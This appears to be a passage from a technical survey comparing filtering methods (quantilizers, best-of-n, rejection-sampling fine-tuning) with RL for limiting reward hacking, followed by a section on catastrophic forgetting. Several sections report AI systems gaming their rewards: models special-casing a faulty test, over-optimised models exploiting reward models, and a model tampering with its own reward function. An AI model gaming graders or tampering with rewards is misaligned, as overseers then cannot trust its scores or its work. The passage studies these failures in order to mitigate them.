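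The bound assumes that hidden costs never cancel against hidden benefits. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, examined what happens when they do. Carey writes an agent's true performance as an explicit reward, which the designer specified, plus an implicit reward, which the designer left out. Suppose the implicit reward averages at least −k under the trusted distribution and never exceeds c, where c is not negative. The true performance of a q-quantilizer is then at least

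E[explicit reward] − k/q − c(1 − q)/q.

If there are no hidden benefits (c = 0), k = 1 and q = 0.1, the hidden loss is at most 10. But suppose half of the base model's outputs have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half have a hidden harm of 101. The average is only −0.5, so the base model looks nearly harmless. A filter that keeps only the harmful half leaves an average of −101, the largest loss the formula allows. If hidden benefits have no upper limit, the quantilizer has no guarantee, and only plain imitation of the trusted distribution has one.

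MIRI also notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If an agent makes ten decisions and draws each from the top tenth of its options, some sequences can become ten billion times as probable as before. Keeping the top tenth of complete runs instead makes no sequence more than ten times as probable. For a language-model agent, filtering whole runs therefore gives a much stronger guarantee than filtering each step separately.

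Carey compared quantilizers with RL agents in three simulated environments with deliberately faulty rewards. In one, a car had to climb out of a valley as quickly as possible, but its reward was its displacement to the right. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but its reward was how far it leaned forward. The third was video pinball, where a player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, a trick the designer wanted to rule out. The quantilizers were networks trained to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations, while the RL agents were trained to maximise the faulty reward.

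All three RL agents scored well on the faulty reward and badly on the true one. The quantilizers did better on the true reward than the RL agents in every environment, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those two was pinball, the only environment in which the guarantee applied. Carey points out that the guarantee covers the ideal distribution, which the trained network only approximated from a sample. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of filtering from the effect of staying close to human behaviour, since the RL agents had no penalty for departing from the demonstrations.

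### Hacks that score higher than correct answers

A learned reward model can score a hack higher than a correct answer. In the example with 19% correct answers and 1% hacks, suppose each round weights correct answers by 1, hacks by 1.5 and everything else by 0. Hacks make up 7% of the target after one round. After ten exact rounds, there are about three hacks (1.5^10/19) for every correct answer, so the model hacks about 75% of the time.

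RL can reach the same point in a single run. If a hack scores 0.1 higher than a correct answer, the tilted target has the same ratio of hacks to correct answers at β = 0.025. At smaller β, almost every output is a hack.

If both kinds of answer passed a fixed threshold, hacks would stay at 5% of the target after any number of exact rounds. Ignoring the differences between high scores can therefore protect a model when those differences are mostly errors, but it discards useful information when they reflect real quality.

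Best-of-n doesn't have this protection. If the hack gets the highest score, best-of-n selects it whenever it appears among the n samples. If the model produces the hack in 1% of samples, that happens about 4% of the time for n = 4, 15% for n = 16 and 63% for n = 100.

### Whether best-of-n is safer than RL

Alignment researchers have debated on an online forum whether best-of-n is safer than RL when both optimise equally hard. The argument for best-of-n is that selection preserves correlations in the base model. If texts that people rate highly also tend to be true, selecting for ratings will usually select for truth. RL changes the network's weights, so it could strengthen whatever produces high ratings without strengthening whatever produces truth.

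The illustration in the debate uses two positively correlated normal variables, which here can stand for an output's score and its true quality. Drawing 1,000 outputs and keeping the one with the highest score also tends to give higher quality. But someone could instead change the distribution to raise scores while leaving quality unchanged. The figures below assume a correlation of 0.5 and standard deviations of 1.

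| | Average score | Average quality | KL from the base model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 5.9 |
| Reward-tilted distribution | 3.24 | 1.62 | 5.3 |
| Score raised on its own | 3.24 | 0 | 7.0 |

The reward-tilted distribution keeps the correlation because the tilt depends only on the score. Among outputs with the same score, quality is distributed exactly as in the base model. The same is true of any method that selects or weights outputs by score alone, including binary filters and best-of-n. If KL-penalised RL reached its target, it would therefore be as safe as best-of-n in this example. The risk the argument describes comes from training that misses the target or has no KL penalty. The researcher who made the argument had not considered the link between KL-penalised RL and Bayesian inference, and became less confident after considering it.

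Those on the other side objected that a language model gives every text some probability, so selection could in principle find anything that RL finds. They agreed that RL goes further in practice, because it often finds texts that the base model would write less than once in exp(30) (about 10^13) attempts, which is more samples than anyone draws. The fair comparison is then with the best of 10^13 samples, which nobody has shown to be safe. One of them expected RL to strengthen both the process that produces truth and the process that produces high ratings, but to strengthen the latter slightly more. The participants nearly agreed in the end that RL might find a different high-scoring solution than selection would, with worse results.

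The argument is weaker for RFT than for best-of-n. Unlike best-of-n, RFT changes the network's weights to imitate the selected outputs, so it could also break a correlation that held in the base model. The compute needed for sampling limits iterated RFT less, too. With exact fits, 22 rounds of best-of-4 are equivalent to a single selection from more than 10^13 samples, but they require only 88 samples in total per training example.

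Other participants in these debates disagreed about whether developers should keep the fine-tuned model close to the base model. One view is that people will never be able to give reliable feedback on some qualities, such as truthfulness, so closeness to existing text is an important safeguard against bad feedback. The other is that closeness is a stopgap and developers should put what they want, including variety, into the reward.

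### Experiments with learned reward models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far developers can optimise against a learned reward model before true quality falls. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced human judges. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised answers from GPT-3-type language models against the proxies, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty.

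In both cases, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of KL(π || a), the curves that fitted the gold scores were

best-of-n: d(α − βd),

RL: d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy, and β here is not the strength of a KL penalty. By these formulas, the best-of-n gold score falls back to the base model's level when the divergence reaches four times its value at the score's peak. For RL, the ratio is about 7.4.

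RL improved and deteriorated more slowly than best-of-n per nat of divergence, but this doesn't make it safer. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare different methods, because a model can move far from the base model in ways that don't affect the reward. When they compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the results looked much more alike. RL at first had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores than best-of-n, but it later reached a higher peak gold score. If both methods selected by proxy score alone, the gap would depend only on the distribution of proxy scores, so the theory predicts roughly similar results.

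Adding a KL penalty to PPO didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence and had much the same effect as stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their training settings, but it suggests that a penalty that looks protective in theory may only slow training down.

If a proxy score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, and true quality is also normally distributed, selecting for higher proxy scores always raises true quality, though by less than the proxy score rises. If quality and noise have equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real. Such noise can't make the gold score fall, so the observed fall means that the proxies had larger errors at the extremes or errors of another kind. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites later proofs that best-of-n leads to reward hacking when n is large,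 and that RL from human feedback can too when large reward errors are common enough.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model design with newer models and compared best-of-n with exponential tilting, the target of KL-penalised RL. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested each on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 sampled answers per prompt.

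In their theory, true quality is normally distributed over outputs with standard deviation σ. For a policy with KL budget K and a proxy trained on M comparisons, the gain in true quality is at most

σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The formula applies to any method of optimisation. Once K exceeds the second term, a larger budget can't raise the limit, and further optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Extra data raises the limit only slowly, since √log M grows by about 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

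The peak gold score followed this slow growth for both methods. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, the curve explained 99.2% of the variance for best-of-n and 99.1% for tilting. With the largest proxy, it explained 97.2% and 97.0%. A curve in log M without the square root fitted nearly as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. Aouad and colleagues computed the tilted distribution by reweighting samples, without training a policy. Their results suggest that the two targets carry similar risks, but don't test whether RFT and RL reach those targets equally well. Gao and colleagues' best-of-n also involved no fine-tuning, so neither study compares RFT with RL.

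A method can also optimise the flawed reward first and then filter. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) derives a target distribution meant to resist reward hacking and gives two ways to sample from it. The first filters outputs from a model already optimised on the flawed reward, accepting each with a probability that depends on how likely that model was to produce it. The second fine-tunes the base model with a bonus added to the reward. In theory both give exactly the same distribution, and calculations on small finite problems confirmed that fine-tuning reaches it. The protection here comes from the target, so a developer can choose whichever method needs less compute. Fine-tuning becomes more attractive when the filter would reject almost every output.

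Avoiding a separate reward model doesn't remove the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that learn directly from pairs of better and worse answers. The methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, followed the same curve Gao and colleagues had found for RL. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline in win rates and may have made it worse.

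### SuperHF

*SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain et al., 2023) made an early case for replacing PPO with filtering. At each step, the model writes a batch of answers to a prompt, for example 16, and the trainer fine-tunes it on the one a reward model scores highest. This is iterated RFT with best-of-n selection. SuperHF adds a penalty β KL(a || π), which trains the model to keep reproducing the base model's outputs.

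The researchers fine-tuned versions of LLaMA, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They measured hacking by how similar different answers were, because over-optimised models tended to repeat themselves. Some appended platitudes to every answer, and some claimed to work in technical support for a large company. Without the penalty, SuperHF earned its highest rewards, but its answers became very similar. With a penalty strength of 0.35, its rewards were slightly lower, and its answers were about as varied as the base model's.

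This result supports the penalty more than the filter, because both runs filtered their samples the same way and only the penalised run kept its variety. The similarity comparison was also between SuperHF runs, so it doesn't show that RL would have hacked more. Similarity is also an imperfect measure of hacking, since a model could exploit flaws in its grader in many different ways.

Comparisons judged by GPT-4 provide more direct evidence, because GPT-4 had no part in the training. Mukobi and colleagues had it compare answers from eight models. SuperHF had the highest overall rating when it started from an instruction-tuned model, while PPO lowered that model's rating. But SuperHF did badly when it started from plain LLaMA, even though its reward had risen, which is a typical sign of over-optimisation. GPT-4's preferences were also partly circular, since it preferred SuperHF to Alpaca (another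 fine-tuned LLaMA), Alpaca to a model trained on answers that people had preferred, and that model to SuperHF.

PPO may have been at a disadvantage because it was hard to tune. The team spent months on it, and 37% of PPO runs in a search over settings diverged. SuperHF was much more stable, though its training took about six times as long. The experiment shows that filtering with a penalty can be a good alternative to PPO, but it doesn't isolate any protection from filtering itself.

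### Correctly filtered samples that increased hacking

Even a filter that removes every hack can leave a model more likely to hack. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by special-casing the wrong one, which counted as a hack. The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if this required special-casing, and it hacked 28% of the time.

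The researchers then sampled ten solutions per problem, selected those that were not hacks, and checked the results with a second language model and by hand. The final set contained 146 honest solutions, each with the model's written reasoning. After ordinary RFT on these samples with the same instruction in the prompt, the model hacked less on new problems. When they removed the instruction from the training prompts but kept the same solutions, the model hacked significantly more than before training.

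The 1/A bound does not apply to this second run because the prompt changed. The bound compares the filtered model with the base model on the same prompt, but here the samples came from a prompt that encouraged hacking, and the model learned to produce them without that encouragement. The target still contained no hacks, so a model that fitted it perfectly on every problem would never hack. The increase must come from how the network generalised from 146 examples.

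The likely cause is the reasoning that preceded the honest solutions. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the test cases, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. One discussed working around the wrong test, although the program that followed was correct. A filter that checks only the final program accepts such texts, and training then makes this kind of reasoning more common. On a new problem, the same reasoning may lead to a hack. Several readers suggested training on the programs without the reasoning, which would test this explanation, but Azarbal and colleagues had not yet done so.

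The effect also depended on the starting model. Training other models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions without the instruction raised hacking in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. In every model, removing the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it.

Azarbal and colleagues found the effect only in this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and say it is almost certainly not why current leading models hack. They also reported that training on honest solutions without the instruction produced nearly as much hacking as training on hacks with the instruction. As one reader objected, these two runs differ in their prompts as well as their solutions, so the comparison makes the effect look larger than it is.

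The way a model generates its samples also mattered in *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024). Iterated RFT on gameable tasks led a model to tamper with its own reward function in rare cases when it had generated the samples by in-context reinforcement learning, but not when it had generated each sample in a single episode. Azarbal and others later used the change of prompt as a possible remedy in RL. Their method generates answers under prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then trains the model to give those answers under more permissive prompts.

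## Why supervised fine-tuning can forget more than reinforcement learning

Training a model on one task can make it worse at others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Several experiments have found that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) causes more forgetting than RL. This is the opposite of what we would expect if forward KL covers every mode of a distribution and reverse KL concentrates on a few. Most of these experiments used SFT on answers that another model had written, so their results may not apply to RFT, which trains a model on its own answers.

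### A model with a spare peak

In *Lecture 10* of his post-training course, Lambert calls this prediction a naive reading. He says it assumes that the model has a single mode, while language models have many. He bases his answer on *Retaining by Doing*, in which Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) simulated both directions of KL with normal distributions.

Their target had an old peak at −3, which represented existing knowledge and held 75% of the probability, and a new peak at 3.5, which represented the new task. They drew the samples for forward KL from the new peak alone and the samples for reverse KL from the model. Each run stopped once the model's overlap with the new peak, on a scale from 0 to 1, had risen by 0.9, or after 1,000 steps.

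When the model had one peak, initially placed over the old target peak, its overlap with the old peak fell by 0.64 under forward KL and by 0.70 under reverse KL, as expected from the labels. Chen and colleagues then gave the model a second peak at 0.5, between the two target peaks. Forward KL stretched the second peak towards the new samples and then took probability from the old peak, reducing the overlap there by 0.12. Reverse KL moved the second peak to the new target and left the old peak largely intact.

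The two runs also differed in learning rate. Forward KL forgot heavily at 0.15 and failed to learn the new peak at 0.01, the rate Chen and colleagues used for reverse KL. They report no results for rates in between. Reverse KL also began to forget when the spare peak started further from the new one.

### The two-mode theorems

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, prove theorems that formalize this picture. They assume that the old and new outputs each follow a normal distribution, with the same covariance but different means. The ideal result is a mixture of the two in which the old outputs have share s. The model is also a mixture of two such distributions, in which the old outputs have share w.

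Their first theorem shows that when the training data contain only new outputs, the forward KL loss rises with w, the weight the model gives to old outputs, even if both of the model's peaks are already in exactly the right places. The best model therefore has w = 0 and no longer produces old outputs. When the two kinds of output never overlap, the rise comes from the term −log(1 − w) in the forward KL, which is 1.39 nats at w = 0.75 and zero only at w = 0.

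The second theorem is that reverse KL towards the ideal mixture has a minimum of zero, at w = s with the new peak in the right place, so the best model keeps the old outputs. The third is that training barely moves an old peak that is already correct. Only old outputs that could be confused with new ones under the model or the target move it, and the bound on this confusion shrinks as exp(−δ²/8), where δ is the distance between the means in standard deviations. For an equal mixture, the probability of confusion under the target is at most 7% at δ = 4 and 0.02% at δ = 8. The fourth theorem is that training converges exponentially fast once the model is close enough to the optimum.

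These theorems differ in both the direction of KL and the target. The forward-KL target contains only new outputs, while the reverse-KL target contains both old and new ones. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan also prove that forward KL keeps exactly the share of old outputs present in its training data. The remaining case, reverse KL with a target containing only new outputs, follows because a KL divergence is zero only when the distributions match.

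| Target | Best w, forward KL | Best w, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| New outputs only | 0 | 0 |
| Mixture with a share s of old outputs | s | s |

In this model, the target alone decides whether the old outputs survive at the optimum, as GX-Chen and colleagues would expect.

The target of KL-penalised RL doesn't always keep the old outputs either. Suppose the base model gives the old outputs 75% of the probability, the grader gives new outputs a reward of 1 and old ones 0, and the penalty strength β is 0.1. The reward-tilted distribution then gives the old outputs about 0.01%. They keep a substantial share only if the grader rewards them about as highly as the new ones.

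Another problem is that small batches may contain no old outputs. If old outputs make up 1% of the model's samples, this happens in 53% of batches of 64. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan suggest mixing in a few stored old samples and reweighting the batch so that the expected gradient stays the same. With 5% stored samples, only 2% of batches would contain no old outputs.

The theorems don't model prompts. A developer who trains a model on chemistry questions usually measures forgetting on other prompts, such as programming problems, and neither SFT nor RL on the chemistry questions has a loss term for those. Forgetting on those prompts happens because all prompts share the same parameters, and the theorems' mixture of two curves doesn't represent this sharing.

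### Experiments with answers from other models

*RL's Razor* compares SFT with GRPO on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using mathematics, chemistry questions and calls to software tools. The RL runs used a binary grader and no KL penalty. For SFT, DeepSeek R1 wrote the mathematics solutions and GPT-4o the chemistry answers, and the researchers kept only correct answers. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between performance on the new task and on six unrelated benchmarks. RL improved on the new task with almost no loss on the benchmarks. SFT also improved on the new task but lost substantial performance on the benchmarks. In SFT runs on the chemistry questions, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off.

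To look for the cause, the researchers used a network small enough to train hundreds of times. They first trained it to classify digits as odd or even and to recognise items of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many different output distributions were fully correct. Whichever training method they used, the loss of accuracy on clothing closely followed KL(base || trained) measured on the digits, with a quadratic curve explaining 96% of the variance. KL(trained || base) explained 93%, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34 to 58%. For the language models, KL(base || trained) explained 71%.

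*RL's Razor* attributes RL's advantage to its on-policy samples, which keep it close to the base model. The paper tested two more methods to help separate the effect of on-policy sampling from that of learning from wrong answers. A policy gradient that trained only on correct samples, which is RFT with new samples at every step, behaved like GRPO. A method that learned from other models' right and wrong answers behaved like SFT.

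The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, policy gradient with a binary grader converges to the fully correct model closest to its starting point. The proof requires each step to fit the filtered version of the current model almost exactly, or at least that the errors have a finite sum. Small steps may not meet this requirement. In the five-answer example, they lead towards a model that always gives answer 2, which is further from the base model than the filtered model is. RL therefore tends to find nearby solutions but is not guaranteed to find the nearest one.

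Chen and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to follow instructions, answer general-knowledge questions (the MMLU test) or solve Countdown puzzles. The answers used for SFT came from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. SFT on MMLU raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score by 11.1 points but lowered its scores on other tasks by an average of 38.5 points. RL with GRPO raised its MMLU score by 14.6 points with no loss on the other tasks. After SFT on Countdown, the same model's win rate on a test of general conversation fell from 41.6% to zero, while after RL it was 42.0%.

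Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference to forgetting, except when the Llama models were trained to follow instructions. Models trained with REINFORCE, a plain policy-gradient method, also forgot little in most cases, though they often learned less. Chen and colleagues conclude that on-policy data is the main reason RL causes less forgetting.

### Training on the model's own answers

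The target in RFT is likely to be much closer to the base model than another author's text is. Even at an acceptance rate of 1%, the filtered model is only 4.6 nats from the base model. If an outside expert instead writes 200-token answers, and the base model typically gives each token half the probability the expert does, the expert's distribution is about 139 nats from the base model.

RFT trains on every kind of answer that the base model gives and the grader accepts, so the first two-mode theorem doesn't apply directly to it. Minimizing forward KL would preserve the proportions of those kinds. If forgetting depends on distance from the base model, RFT should forget little.

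The digit experiment in *RL's Razor* supports this. It includes SFT on labels drawn from the fully correct distribution closest to the starting network, which is that network's filtered model. This is in effect a single round of RFT, and it caused less forgetting than RL did.

With language models, however, Chen and colleagues found that RFT caused heavy forgetting. Their Self-SFT method sampled five answers per prompt from the initial model, kept all the correct ones and trained on them for two epochs (passes over the data). The table gives the average drop in performance on other tasks, in percentage points.

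| Model and new task | Self-SFT (one round of RFT) | SFT on the 70B model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 6.9 | 26.2 | 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 34.6 | 28.9 | 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 25.3 | 24.2 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 3.0 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 14.0 | 11.9 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 | 29.5 | 0.9 |

Self-generated answers clearly reduced forgetting in the instruction task and for Qwen on Countdown. In the other three cases, they did slightly worse than the larger model's answers. Self-SFT forgot more than GRPO in every case.

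The trained models had apparently moved far beyond their targets. Chen and colleagues estimated KL(base || trained) at 39 for the Llama model after Self-SFT on MMLU, compared with 4 after GRPO. If a base model is right half the time, raising its accuracy to 99% without changing the proportions among correct answers or among wrong ones gives a KL(base || trained) of 1.6 nats. Removing errors is therefore unlikely to explain a value of 39. The divergence was also less predictive of forgetting than in *RL's Razor*, with a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and tasks. On MMLU, the Qwen model forgot more after Self-SFT than after SFT on the larger model's answers, although the divergence after Self-SFT was only a third as large.

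A model can drift even when its target is the base model. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes an experiment in which fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on its own outputs made it worse at following instructions. With unlimited samples, the first update would be zero, because the model already matches its data. But in a finite batch, the frequencies of outputs never exactly match the model's probabilities, so each update changes the model slightly. The data then come from an older version of the model, and the mismatch grows.

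Generating new samples during training seems to prevent most of this forgetting. When Chen and colleagues sampled new answers at the start of every epoch (iterated RFT), two Qwen models matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. The first epoch should be almost the same as in Self-SFT, so much of Self-SFT's forgetting presumably came from its second pass over the same texts. Training a new model by SFT on the answers sampled during a GRPO run also caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO, even though the new model hadn't written those answers.

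The direction of KL can't explain the difference between one round of RFT and several, because every round minimises a forward KL. Iterated RFT may narrow the model's answers on the trained task and still preserve its abilities on other tasks.

### The learning rate

Chen and colleagues found that Self-SFT forgot less with a smaller learning rate, but it didn't reach RL's accuracy on the new task even after ten epochs. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, dispute that SFT has to trade accuracy on the new task for less forgetting. They repeated the MMLU experiment on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where Chen and colleagues had seen the most forgetting from SFT. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, which allow more updates per epoch, SFT matched GRPO's accuracy on MMLU with essentially no loss on other tasks.

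They found a similar pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools. The gentler settings scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but 9.27 points higher on the old ones. A developer who chose settings by new-task accuracy alone would have picked the run that forgot more. *RL's Razor* varied the SFT learning rate for its language models, but never below 0.00001, so it may have missed better settings.

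Joshi and colleagues also tested self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), a way to learn on-policy from demonstrations. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) proposed the method, in which the model writes its own answer and learns to match the next-token probabilities of a copy of itself that is given the demonstration. SDFT tolerated a wider range of settings than SFT, but it also forgot badly when those settings were tuned only for the new task. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) reports that a related on-policy method learned new tasks faster but failed to prevent forgetting.

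*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of the effects of data source and KL direction. The researchers trained small student models to match the next-token probabilities of larger teachers. They computed the loss over the whole vocabulary at every token, which let them use either forward or reverse KL with texts generated by either the teacher or the student. They tried each of the four combinations at two learning rates on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems, with three runs per setting.

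Average scores on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at the higher rate, which was five times as large. The source of the texts and the direction of KL had much smaller effects. In further runs on the arithmetic task, students trained on the teacher's texts forgot slightly less at nearly every learning rate. Forward KL reached 71 to 73% accuracy on the new tasks in every setting, so lowering the learning rate barely reduced its accuracy. Reverse KL ranged from 35 to 72% and worked better with the student's own texts.

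On-policy data helped students solve harder versions of the arithmetic problems, so it may still be worth the extra sampling for reasons other than forgetting.

These students learned from a full set of probabilities at every token, which gives a much less noisy signal than RFT's accepted samples. The teachers also came from the same model families as the students, so their texts were probably more like the students' own than an unrelated author's would be. Piskorz and colleagues therefore separate the two factors for distillation but not for training with a binary grader. The missing experiment for RFT would retune Self-SFT as Joshi and colleagues retuned ordinary SFT, then compare it with iterated RFT and GRPO at equal accuracy on the new task.
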